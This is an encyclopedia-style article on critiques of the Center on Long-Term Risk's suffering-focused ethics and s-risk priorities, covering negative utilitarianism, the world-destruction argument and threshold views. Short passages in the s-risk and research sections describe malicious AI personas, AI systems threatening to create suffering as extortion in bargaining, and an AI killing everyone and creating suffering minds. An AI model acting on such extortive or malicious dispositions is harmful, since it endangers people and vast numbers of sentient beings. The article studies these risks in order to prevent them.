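# Criticism of the Center on Long-Term Risk's suffering-focused ethics and s-risk priorities

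## What the Center on Long-Term Risk holds and what its critics dispute

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small research charity in London that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, above all suffering that powerful AI systems might cause. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It belongs with the movement's longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists worry chiefly that humanity might die out, but CLR worries more about futures in which humanity or its machines survive and spread, and enormous numbers of beings suffer. Some critics reject the ethics behind this priority, and others reject the forecasts. A few think spreading CLR's ideas is risky even if they are right.

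### The organisation and its defenders

Volunteers founded CLR in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page records no expenses for that year and $28,422 for 2014. FRI became a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, and took its present name on 6 March 2020. When it announced the change, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the old name "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group. Its staff kept the word "suffering" in the tagline and mission statement but left it out of the name because academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism. CLR became an independent UK charity at the end of 2021.

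The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports on its two current research streams. One is experimental and concerns personas, CLR's term for the bundles of correlated traits that language models absorb from their training text. Later training can bring out an undesirable persona, and CLR's researchers study how this happens and how to steer it. In 2026 they decided to narrow the work to malevolent personas, with traits such as sadism and spite.

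The conceptual stream is about bargaining. Suppose two AI systems are dividing a resource, and each has irrevocably committed itself to demanding 60% of it. The demands cannot both be met, and the result may be a ruinous fight. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni looks for changes to how such parties bargain that would leave all of them better off than under their original strategies, whatever those were. For example, the two systems might agree beforehand to simulate a war and honour its outcome instead of waging a real one. Neither would have to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of a fair split. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to find such arrangements by themselves in most cases. The agenda is mainly about stopping early systems, or their developers, from making hasty commitments that rule out such arrangements.

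Several people defend this programme or the ethics behind it, and not all of them speak for CLR. Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft engineer, cofounded FRI, raised its entire 2015 budget and wrote many of its early essays. He remains an adviser, according to the EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik* page. Lukas Gloor wrote FRI's main statement of its ethics and, with David Althaus, its main statement of its priorities. Magnus Vinding belongs to a separate organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Tomasik also advises. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) defends the moral view at book length, and he has since written with the philosopher Simon Knutsson. Vinding and Knutsson hold a stricter position than CLR's, so an argument that refutes it may not apply to CLR.

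### Suffering-focused ethics and its grades

Suffering-focused ethics is a group of moral views that prioritise reducing suffering over creating happiness. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), Gloor describes most of these views as pluralistic, meaning they hold that other things matter too. In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) add that the category has no sharp boundary. They include views that combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights to life and autonomy, and views that apply the priority to public policy but not to private life.

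Gloor's essay rests on intuitions about cases rather than on a finished theory. In one case, 1,000 beings live in misery on one planet and another planet is empty. A traveller with time for one trip can either relieve the 1,000 or fill the empty planet with a million happy beings. Gloor expects many readers to choose the 1,000. In another case, the choice is between painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. Anyone who chooses death seems to believe that, at least in their own life, no pleasure on offer makes up for torture. These cases support different conclusions. A person could help the miserable planet first because existing beings have a claim that merely possible beings lack, and still think that happiness can outweigh agony within a life.

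Negative utilitarianism is the best-known form of suffering-focused ethics and the one critics usually attack. It holds that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. The idea goes back to remarks by Karl Popper in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. R. N. Smart named the view in a critical reply, where he objected that it would favour destroying the world. Popper answered that he had meant only a rule of thumb for public policy.

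In his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, addressed to friends in effective altruism, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished four grades of negative utilitarianism. Here *S* is the total suffering in an outcome and *H* is the total happiness, which Ord uses to mean whatever makes life go well.

- **Absolute:** only suffering counts. The better outcome is the one with the smaller *S*, and *H* is irrelevant except where happiness happens to reduce suffering.
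- **Lexical:** both count, but no amount of happiness outweighs any amount of suffering, however small. *H* only breaks ties between outcomes with equal *S*.
- **Lexical threshold:** happiness can make up for suffering, but only to a point. Past a certain amount, suffering is too bad for any quantity of happiness to compensate. A pinprick may fall below the threshold and a million people in agony above it.
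- **Weak:** both count and suffering counts for more. In the simplest version the value of an outcome is *H* − *kS*, where *k* is greater than 1. Classical utilitarianism, which weights happiness and suffering equally, sets *k* at 1.

Ord argues against all four. But he also describes people who accept the classical theory and believe that, in many common cases, relieving suffering is a more effective use of effort than promoting happiness. He calls that position "perfectly reasonable" and thinks almost all classical utilitarians would share it.

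CLR's official position is milder than most of this list. Its *About us* page states that suffering, especially extreme suffering, "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness", and places this within "commonsensical value pluralism" and a strong focus on cooperation. Because of the word "easily", a weak negative utilitarian with a large *k* could accept the sentence, and so could a believer in a threshold or someone who is not a utilitarian at all. An absolute negative utilitarian would find it much too weak. Ord's objections to the absolute and lexical grades therefore don't apply to CLR's stated view. The objections to the other two may apply, particularly since Gloor's essay gives a whole section to the intuition that nothing can counterbalance torture-level suffering.

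Knutsson and Vinding go further, holding that preventing severe suffering is always more important than creating anything of positive value. They also find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. In their view, excitement and gladness exist, but a life can at best be free of flaws. They regard the claim that nothing has positive value for its own sake as controversial and do not rest their case on it.

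### What counts as an s-risk

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. LessWrong's page *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* defines that scale as suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by Althaus and Gloor, instead requires the amount to be significant relative to the future suffering that present actions could be expected to affect. If the future will contain vast amounts of suffering in any case, an event could meet the first definition but be too small to meet the second.

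Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. It is one kind of existential risk, a broader term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that also covers the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Althaus and Gloor thought the broader term grouped together outcomes that should be kept separate. In their example, an event adds 10^25 unhappy individuals to a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. The event is an s-risk because the unhappy individuals would outnumber everyone alive today by more than a quadrillion to one. But they make up only about one in ten billion of that future's population, and humanity has survived and achieved nearly everything it could, so the event is not an existential risk. A painless extinction would be an existential risk but not an s-risk, and an AI system that killed everyone and then created vast numbers of suffering minds would be both.

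The example also shows how much depends on the moral weights. If each unhappy life is as bad as each happy life is good, a classical utilitarian would value preventing the 10^25 unhappy lives about as highly as lowering the chance of that future's extinction by one in ten billion. A weak negative utilitarian would judge the whole future worse than nothing only if *k* exceeded ten billion. On an absolute or lexical view, no number of happy lives could outweigh the unhappy ones, and on a threshold view, whether they could depends on where the threshold lies.

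Suffering on this scale could arise as a by-product. An AI system indifferent to suffering might build workforces of sentient machines, or run detailed simulations of past life on Earth, to serve some other goal. Factory farming is the usual precedent. No one set out to make animals suffer, yet by 2020 meat production was killing about 70 billion land animals a year. A sadistic or vengeful agent, human or artificial, could also cause suffering deliberately if it controlled powerful technology. Conflict between powerful AI systems can lead to deliberate harm even if nobody enjoys it. If one side cares about suffering and its rival does not, the rival can threaten to create suffering to extract concessions, and may carry out the threat when bargaining fails. Researchers also include suffering that arises naturally and that a future civilisation does too little to relieve, like the suffering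 of wild animals on Earth today.

CLR has shifted its emphasis among these routes. The 2016 essay focused on indifferent AI, with extortion as a secondary concern. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* puts the deliberate creation of suffering first, both within and outside conflict, because CLR considers a misaligned AI that is merely indifferent to people better than a malicious one. Doubts about whether a machine's internal subroutines can suffer are therefore less directly relevant to CLR's present work than to its early essays.

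### The argument, link by link

DiGiovanni also wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*. The guide's premises, slightly expanded here, are that reducing suffering has moral priority; that the future may contain far more sentient beings than have lived so far, so most preventable suffering may occur then; that the worst outcomes are real possibilities that few people work on; and that some of them can be prevented.

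Ord and other moral critics dispute the claim about priority. An inequality in the 2016 essay clarifies the disagreement. Let *R* be the expected ratio of happiness (*H*) to suffering (*S*) in the future. If value is *H* − *kS*, then making it likelier that there will be a future is good only when *R* is greater than *k*. Althaus and Gloor thought *R* was above 1, plausibly well above it, so their estimate favours survival for a classical utilitarian, who sets *k* at 1. They also reported that some prominent effective altruists had privately put *R* at a million to one, which Althaus and Gloor considered far too high. Two people can therefore disagree about extinction because they differ over *k*, which is a moral dispute, or over *R*, which is largely an empirical one. If *k* is infinite, as it is on the absolute and lexical grades, forecasts of *R* make no difference.

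Some people dispute the claim about the future because, although they accept that future beings matter, they doubt that anyone can predictably help those beings. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. The guide suggests looking for near-term events that would lock in conditions for a very long time, such as the goals of the first dominant AI system, because a forecaster would then need to predict events only up to the lock-in. It concedes that working out which locked-in states are worse may still be very hard. CLR's own *Research* page lists a paper on this doubt by Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton and two colleagues. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025) develops ways to set aside consequences that one cannot assess, and concludes that doing so favours helping people in the near term over longtermism. Clifton was CLR's executive director until January 2025.

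Other critics think s-risks are too unlikely to be the top priority. They argue that future people will want good outcomes and work to bring them about, whereas the very worst outcomes seem to require things to go wrong in quite particular ways. Althaus and Gloor answered that many separate routes lead to astronomical suffering, so the chance that at least one occurs may be fairly high even if each is improbable. This reasoning is valid, but it includes no estimate of the combined probability. The guide grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and argues instead that they are neglected, so the best opportunities to work on them probably remain open. That was easier to argue in 2016, when FRI described itself as the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were following up research on malicious personas that CLR had helped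 to start, which CLR welcomed in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

The 2016 essay compared creating a utopia to hitting a bullseye and argued that avoiding whole classes of terrible outcomes could be easier. Critics question whether anyone knows how to avoid them, and whether trying might make matters worse. CLR takes this backfire risk seriously and has a separate line of research on when it is safe to intervene, much of it unpublished.

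Some objections concern what CLR and its allies should say in public, and these could be right even if the whole argument is sound. Some critics worry about information hazards, meaning harm from spreading true ideas. Some longtermists fear that talk of preferring extinction to a bad future would wreck cooperation.

The parts of the argument are separable, so a person can support s-risk work and reject negative utilitarianism. A classical utilitarian might do so because they think s-risks are unusually neglected and cheap to reduce. So might someone unsure which moral theory is true, since nearly all moral theories condemn mass agony but disagree about what is worth creating. Some of the work needs no special moral premise. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing malicious personas probably lowers existential risk as well as s-risk.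 A person can also consistently accept negative utilitarianism and reject s-risk work. A strict negative utilitarian who thinks no one can foresee the far future has good reason to spend money instead on reducing factory farming or relieving extreme pain in people alive today.

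## Does giving priority to suffering have unacceptable implications?

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would make it right to kill everyone. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem in 1955 for his own theory that no good could counterbalance certain evils. R. N. Smart raised it in English three years later, as Knutsson (2017) recounts in *The World Destruction Argument*, and Ord repeated it in 2013. The argument has four steps.

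1. The right act is the one that leads to the least suffering.
2. If sentient life continues, it will contain a great deal more suffering. If every sentient being died now, there would be no more.
3. Someone who could kill everyone should therefore do so, provided the killing caused less suffering than it prevented. A painless method would be ideal, but a violent one could pass the test too.
4. Killing everyone would be terribly wrong, so the theory in the first step is false.

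Ord thinks most people want humanity to continue because they see something of positive value in it. A strict negative utilitarian can't give that reason. On the absolute and lexical versions, the argument needs only a single future pinprick. On a threshold view, it needs at least one future case of suffering beyond the threshold, which is close to certain unless the threshold is extraordinarily high. On a weak view, the conclusion depends on the forecast of future happiness and suffering.

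CLR could use its stated pluralism to resist the argument at the third step. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, Vinding notes that people who give suffering priority often also believe in rights that prohibit killing. But a right not to be killed doesn't settle whether it would be bad if an asteroid killed everyone instantly. To call that outcome bad, a person has to think that the good in future lives outweighs the suffering, or that something else counts heavily, such as people's wish to go on living. CLR's wording is compatible with either answer and doesn't commit it to one.

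### Killing everyone and replacing them

Knutsson replies to critics who prefer classical utilitarianism by arguing that their theory has implications at least as bad. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described one such implication in 1984, which is that a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people take their place. Later writers kept citing the argument against negative utilitarianism but almost never mentioned Jamieson's.

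Knutsson compares five cases, two of which count against negative utilitarianism. In Elimination, someone can painlessly kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth. In Paradise with Suffering, someone can kill everyone in a world that has become a paradise but would still contain some mild, brief suffering. The other three cases count against classical utilitarianism. In Traditional Utilitarian Elimination, future suffering will exceed future happiness, so a classical utilitarian should end sentient life. In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, perhaps sentient machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Suboptimal Paradise is the same, except that the people killed live in a paradise with no suffering.

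The parallel is close in one way, because both theories judge an act only by its results, so neither gives anyone a claim against being killed when the total improves. Classical utilitarianism can also require killing where negative utilitarianism forbids it. Suppose the present population would have 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, its replacements would have 200 and 50, and the only choice is between leaving people alone and replacing them. A classical utilitarian must kill, because happiness minus suffering would rise from 90 to 150, while a negative utilitarian must not, because suffering would rise from 10 to 50.

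However, a replaced world still contains things worth having, unlike an empty one, so someone horrified mainly by the loss of everything good can consistently find replacement less bad. Knutsson thinks the comparison favours negative utilitarianism, because people accept killing to prevent harm more readily than killing to create benefits. His examples include euthanising an injured animal and a police officer shooting someone who is about to hurt others. These aren't much like the disputed cases, because the animal benefits from its death and the person the officer shoots is the source of the danger. In Paradise with Suffering, the victims are innocent people with excellent lives, and they die to prevent a mild pain.

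Traditional Utilitarian Elimination depends on facts about the world, and animals are important here because there are so many of them. Knutsson reports two experts' ratings of the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They nearly agreed about caged hens, rating their lives −8 and −7, but for chickens raised for meat, one gave 3 and the other −8. Since the experts disagree so widely about one of the most common farm animals, a classical utilitarian can't be very confident that the world's current balance of well-being is positive.

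Knutsson's conclusion is about the choice between forms of consequentialism, the view that only results make acts right or wrong. It is therefore a good answer to Ord, who is "very sympathetic towards Utilitarianism", but it has almost no force against someone who rejects both theories and thinks that killing everyone is wrong whatever the results.

### Would violence reduce suffering?

Negative utilitarians usually add that trying to kill everyone would be a very poor way to reduce suffering. Knutsson collects the reasons, many of them from Tomasik. If only humans died, more wild animals would live and suffer on the land humans had used, with nobody to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. A later civilisation might spread through space and cause more suffering than humans would have. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Advanced AI is more likely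 than nuclear war to cause extinction, but it is also more likely to fill space with new sentient beings, which could be far worse by a negative utilitarian's standards.

On the other hand, extinction would stop humans from multiplying suffering beyond Earth, and a successor species might not have time to evolve before the planet became uninhabitable. Knutsson doesn't claim to settle which considerations are stronger. The case against violence looks strong for anything a person could attempt now, because it would most likely fail and add a great deal of misery, but the case is weaker for a hypothetical method that is certain to work.

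Critics can also say that this is the wrong reason to reject mass murder. Most people would still condemn it if the method were certain to work. Some utilitarians respond that a good person should develop a character that rules out such acts. Knutsson rejects that defence for both theories because, under either one, the act would still be right whenever it had the best results. He adds that the best character for a head of state might even include a readiness to kill in extreme circumstances.

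Ord makes a similar argument about single lives. If most lives contain more bad than good, then other things being equal, it would be good if one's mother died, and the best healthcare system would be one that saved few people. Vinding answers that a life can prevent much more suffering than it contains, and that some versions of negative utilitarianism count a thwarted wish to live as bad in itself. Vinding thinks a negative utilitarian would model healthcare on Belgium and the Netherlands, which allow wide access to pain relief and voluntary euthanasia, rather than on North Korea, which is Ord's example. This is much more believable as policy advice than Ord's version. But Vinding's point about preventing suffering gives the mother's life only instrumental value, so it doesn't answer Ord's objection about her death in itself.

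### Happiness that nobody misses

Some of Ord's objections involve no killing. In one, a utopia of love and joy with no suffering is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its people with the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent this. In another, one inhabitant of the utopia will prick a thumb on a rose thorn, but the smell of the rose will more than make up for it. A lexical negative utilitarian must reduce the whole utopia to muzak and potatoes if that would prevent the prick.

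Vinding objects that words like "threat" and "loss" make readers imagine disappointed people, even though the case stipulates that nobody suffers from the change. A fairer version would start with no world and offer a choice between creating blissful beings and creating perfectly untroubled ones. Vinding thinks it is then unclear that choosing the untroubled world would be a mistake.

Gloor's theory of tranquilism supports this reply. It holds that an untroubled state doesn't need improving and that pleasure matters where it relieves a craving or other discomfort. Knutsson, who draws on Gloor, goes further and reports never having had an experience that felt better than neutral. Even major accomplishments brought mainly relief, sometimes with excitement about what came next. Many people would describe their own best moments differently. Knutsson allows that they may not be mistaken and that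 the disagreement may be about how one chooses to label experiences.

Correcting for status quo bias makes Ord's cases less shocking, but it doesn't fully resolve them. An absolute negative utilitarian must still say that the blissful world is no better than the untroubled one, because on that view happiness doesn't count even as a tie-breaker. CLR's milder view doesn't imply this.

### Trades that people accept for themselves

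Ord's main argument also applies to the weaker views. People accept some discomfort for something they enjoy, as when they go to the gym or run for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, where a unit measures how much an experience adds to or takes from a person's well-being. If moral value is happiness minus *k* times suffering (*H* − *kS*), each trade has a value of 10 − 5*k*, which is negative whenever *k* is greater than 2. A weak negative utilitarian who gives suffering that much weight would have to call the trade wrong, even though each person gains 5 units of well-being.

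A smaller weight doesn't solve the problem. At *k* = 1.5, a trade of 5 units of suffering for 6 of happiness leaves each person 1 unit better off but has a moral value of −1.5. A similar example exists for any *k* above 1.

Vinding's most useful reply is to redefine the units as measures of how intense an experience feels. Suffering might then harm a person three times as much as equally intense happiness benefits them. Five units of suffering would reduce well-being by 15 units, more than the 10 units of happiness would add, so the trade would be bad for the person as well as morally bad. This removes the contradiction, but it moves the extra weight into the theory of what is good for a person, leaving the moral theory to add up well-being as a classical utilitarian would. Ord's argument still applies to anyone who thinks suffering deserves extra *moral* weight, beyond the harm it does to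 the sufferer.

The dispute is then partly about how people value their own experiences. Vinding suggests that many everyday trades really serve to prevent suffering, since exercise prevents ill health and a play relieves boredom. A classical utilitarian could also override people's wishes by requiring them to endure agony for a pleasure they would rather do without. In Tomasik's informal survey of 99 people, about 45% said they would not accept one minute of intense suffering in exchange for any number of additional happy years. The survey was small and the choice hypothetical, but it suggests that not everyone sees such trades as Ord does. Most respondents did not refuse, however, and a strict threshold view might forbid them a trade they wanted.

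This objection applies most directly to CLR's stated position. A pluralist can reply that respecting people's choices also matters, and can therefore let them make the trade. This reply works when people choose for themselves, but it gives no guidance about future beings whom nobody can ask.

### Can enough happiness outweigh agony?

Ord argues against the lexical threshold view by describing a series of pains running from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the one below it, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. With 100 steps, each at most doubling the badness, agony is at most 2^100 (about 10^30) times as bad. A threshold view allows some happiness to outweigh a pinprick, so enough happiness should outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender must accept a sudden jump in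 the badness of pain, a sudden jump in the effect of adding one more pinprick, or a limit on how much good happiness can do.

Vinding replies that Ord has assumed that real numbers can represent value and that the numbers simply add up. A person can indeed think one agony worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it "infinitely" worse, but a version of the chain works without real numbers. If, for each pain in the series, some number of the slightly milder pains would be at least as bad, we can replace one agony with many slightly milder pains, each of those with many milder still, and so on. If "at least as bad as" also carries over from step to step, and other people's pains don't alter each comparison, the series ends with a huge number of pinpricks that are at least as bad as the agony.

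Vinding's other reply, that the threshold need not be sharp, is better suited to this version. Vinding cites work by Knutsson on many-valued logic, in which statements can be partly true. A defender might say that no single step clearly fails but that several are only partly true, so a long chain of them proves little.

In the online post *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, Alexander asks what makes suffering too extreme to offset. If the answer is intensity, one person just above the line counts for more than a billion people just below it. A mugger who threatened to push one person over the line could demand that you hurt any number of others almost as badly. If the answer is the total amount, stepping on a Lego brick could outweigh joy for billions once a population's suffering is close to the limit. A defender replied in the comments that suffering just short of extreme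 feels extremely different from extreme suffering. The defender argued that pain can lessen at every step without ever reaching the milder state, just as subtracting 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on from 1 never brings it down to 0.2. This reply assumes a real gap in experience between the two kinds of suffering, which the arithmetic can't establish.

Others are willing to add up small harms. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* that dust specks in enough people's eyes would be worse than one person's torture. Many people find that as hard to accept as anything in the threshold view.

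### Looking for a case without a classical parallel

Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, concedes that many of the usual counterexamples have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, and tries to find some that don't. The main one is a choice between two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person has a century of torture while everyone else has a century with neither pleasure nor pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so a negative utilitarian who adds pains together must choose the torture. Yet the blissful outcome seems better for everyone, and it is more equal and contains no torture.

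In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, Vinding responds that a threshold view avoids the case, since on that view no number of pinpricks outweighs torture. If the bliss is removed, a classical utilitarian also chooses torture for one person over enough pinpricks. Vinding then offers a counterexample to classical utilitarianism with two options. In the first, everyone has a century of neutral experience. In the second, one person has a century of torture, while everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and then one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, the tiny pleasures together outweigh the one person's century of torture, so a classical utilitarian must choose the second option.

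The two cases are more symmetrical than either side acknowledges. Gustafsson's torture option looks worse for everyone only if bliss is good for people. On a tranquilist view, everyone except the torture victim is better off under that option, because they avoid the pinprick. Vinding's torture option looks terrible for everyone only if 50 years of pleasure don't make up for 50 years of torture. By classical standards they do, and everyone but one person ends up slightly better off. Each example will mostly convince people who already reject the other side's account of what is good for a person.

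Gustafsson raises a separate objection to threshold views by comparing two options. In the first, everyone has a century of bliss, after which one person has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the second, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. A threshold view with a sharp line favours the second option. Vinding suggests placing the line between discomfort and genuine pain, so that the second option contains only discomfort. That helps only because the line is so low, and a low line brings back the pinprick problem. If the line is near torture, where most of the view's supporters would want it, everyone in the second option spends a century in near-torture. Vinding's other reply is again to deny that the line is sharp.

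### An argument for the threshold

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives the threshold view from premises that many people find plausible. One is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The other is that adding any number of happy lives can be outweighed by adding enough of those slightly bad ones. Mogensen also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking.

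Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of slightly bad lives. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times *k* slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. So one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, adding a happy population along with enough slightly bad lives makes things worse. Adding the same happy population with one tortured life instead must then be worse still, so no amount of happiness in other people's lives can make up for that one life.

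Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. Even without the assumption that all populations are comparable, a similar conclusion follows for some larger number of tortured lives. A classical utilitarian will reject the first premise and accept that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Ord's chain of small steps leads to the same result. One can also reject the second premise and say that some lives are so good that adding them justifies any number of slightly bad ones. Each of these responses has a drawback, so a critic can't dismiss the threshold view merely because it is strange.

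The familiar worry about extinction applies here in a milder form. Mogensen's conclusion ranks outcomes without prescribing actions, so it is compatible with a duty not to kill and with other reasons to preserve humanity. The threshold could also be so extreme that no life ever reaches it. But the threshold view requires only one life that does, and Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people, among whom even a very rare kind of life would probably occur.

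## Are s-risks likely enough and preventable enough to come first?

Even someone who gives suffering great moral weight has to ask how likely astronomical suffering is and whether anyone can make it less likely. In an online discussion in 2017, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable than existential risks, and that the available interventions were perhaps 10 times less effective. The good that a year's work does is roughly the probability of the bad outcome, times the share of that probability the work removes, times how bad the outcome would be. With these guesses, s-risk work does more good than work on existential risks only if the outcomes it prevents are more than 1,000 times as bad.

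Christiano gave these figures in a comment, without a model or data, and the threshold depends on them. For example, if the interventions worked equally well, s-risks would need to be only 100 times as bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives no probability that could replace his guess, and neither does the Center's summer 2026 update.

Christiano applied the tenfold discount only to direct interventions. He thought studying s-risks and looking for new interventions was much more attractive, and probably worth some resources even for people who weigh pleasure and pain in the usual way. Most of CLR's work is research of this kind. The guess is therefore an argument against putting s-risks first, but not against having a small group study them.

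### How much worse than extinction?

Christiano was answering someone who thought an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely. Christiano agreed that anyone who really thinks s-risks are a million times worse should worry mainly about them. They disagreed about people who are unsure and try to average over several views.

Suppose someone gives equal odds to the view that the bad outcome matters as much as the good future that extinction would prevent and the view that it matters a million times as much. The average depends on which outcome is used as the fixed unit.

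- **The good outcome is worth 1.** The bad outcome then counts for either 1 or 1,000,000, which averages about 500,000. The expected ratio of bad to good is about 500,000.
- **The bad outcome counts for 1.** The good outcome is then worth either 1 or one millionth, which averages about 0.5. The ratio is about 2.

The first ratio easily passes Christiano's threshold of 1,000 and the second falls short by a factor of 500, although the person's beliefs are the same. Both calculations follow Christiano's sound advice to compare the average value of the bad outcome with the average value of the good one, rather than average the ratio between them. The results still differ because the two moral views share no natural unit.

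A common unit is easier to find when the uncertainty is about facts. Christiano put the chance that good experiences could take as few resources to produce as bad ones above 25%. If some stock of resources could produce 1 unit of suffering, it could then produce at least 0.25 units of happiness on average, even if every other possibility contributes nothing. For someone who weights the two equally, the ratio of suffering to expected happiness is at most 4. A million-to-one ratio therefore has to come mostly from the moral weight given to suffering, not from doubts about how efficiently anyone can produce happiness.

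In a 2012 blog post, the researcher Carl Shulman had defended the view that pleasure and pain are equally easy to produce. He imagined computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per joule of energy, and other hardware designed to do the same for pain. By symmetry, he expected the two to be equally productive. Pain seems easier to produce today, but a participant in the 2017 discussion gave an evolutionary explanation. Animals that could easily trigger their own pleasure would neglect food and mates, so natural selection made pleasure hard to get without doing something that aids survival or reproduction. Pain needed no such limit because animals don't look for ways to hurt themselves. Someone designing an artificial mind could leave out the limit on pleasure.

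In a separate reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain is. We could call units of fear and pride "fearons" and "pridons", but we still couldn't say which emotion takes more energy to produce. One candidate unit is the smallest difference in feeling that a subject can notice, but engineers might build a machine that produces huge numbers of these differences without seeming to suffer very badly. Knutsson adds that pain hardware could be easier to design even if both kinds ran equally efficiently. These are good reasons to doubt Shulman's equality, but they don't show that pain is easier to produce. The lack of defined units is also a problem for Althaus and Gloor, whose 2016 ratio of future happiness to future suffering needs units of both.

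In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, Vinding questions whether the best pleasure could be as intense as the worst suffering. The argument relies on much the same view of pleasure as Gloor's tranquilism, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that view.

### Is suffering too vague to measure?

Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that seeks mathematical descriptions of experience, raised a more basic objection in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (2017). He argued that FRI, as CLR was then called, had no workable definition of the suffering it wanted to prevent. His main target was Tomasik's view that consciousness is nothing more than certain processes in the brain, and that it is partly up to us which processes to call suffering.

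Johnson's first worry was that this leaves no way to settle disagreements about what can suffer. Tomasik thinks that many animals suffer, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist with a similar view of the mind, was confident that they don't. If the boundary of suffering is partly a choice, no discovery could show which of them is right, and artificial minds will be harder to judge than animals.

Johnson also argued that there is no objective fact about which computation a physical object performs. If someone shakes a bag of popcorn, the moving kernels match the steps of a program that simulates torture under some contrived interpretation. If suffering is a kind of computation, then there is no clear answer to whether shaking the bag tortured anyone. Tomasik had already granted that computations depend on an observer's interpretation, but replied that some interpretations are more natural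 and useful than others. Johnson agreed and asked FRI to turn that remark into a system.

Max Daniel, then FRI's executive director, pointed out that "table" is vague in the same way and that nobody minds. Johnson answered that FRI wanted to use the word "suffering" far outside its ordinary setting, for simulated brains and even video game characters. One FRI researcher doubted that suffering is impossible to define objectively, and said that three papers then in progress didn't assume Tomasik's view. Another said that FRI had employed people who believed consciousness was an objective feature of the world.

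These replies show that FRI could do useful work without agreeing on a theory of consciousness, but some forecasts still depend on one. Almost everyone accepts that tortured people suffer, so Johnson's objection hardly affects an s-risk with human victims. But an estimate of the accidental suffering inside an AI system's subroutines could be zero or astronomical, depending on which computations count as suffering. Johnson's own alternative, which uses the symmetry of a mathematical object to measure how pleasant an experience is, had not yet been tested.

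### Which bad futures are likely?

Even if pain and pleasure took the same resources to produce, people may be more likely to end up with pain. Althaus argued in the 2017 discussion that a very good future needs many things to go right. Its inhabitants would have to escape pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness and death, whereas one sadistic programmer or totalitarian regime might be enough for a dystopia. If a good future had ten independent requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten would be only about 35%.

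The requirements probably aren't independent, though. Althaus granted that an AI system with the right values could secure them all together, but noted that building one also takes many successful steps. A future that misses one requirement may also be disappointing without being an s-risk, such as a rich civilisation with many lonely people. The argument is much better evidence that utopia is hard to reach than that astronomical suffering is likely.

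In the same discussion, Gloor conceded that existential risks would probably still matter more for anyone who accepts Shulman's equal efficiency. Gloor thought that futures in which AI design goes wrong could be extremely bad by today's standards, but that most of their suffering would be accidental and fall far short of what an agent could produce by aiming at suffering. Gloor also expected more futures to contain powerful agents aiming at good outcomes than at bad ones. Gloor didn't accept equal efficiency, but was confident that s-risks come first only for people who care much more about reducing suffering than about promoting happiness.

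Christiano thought that even a negative utilitarian should care only about suffering that some agent has deliberately maximised. Of the causes then under discussion, Christiano thought only conflict and unknown causes were likely to produce such suffering. CLR's current work on conflict and sadistic AI answers this criticism better than its early work on indifferent AI did.

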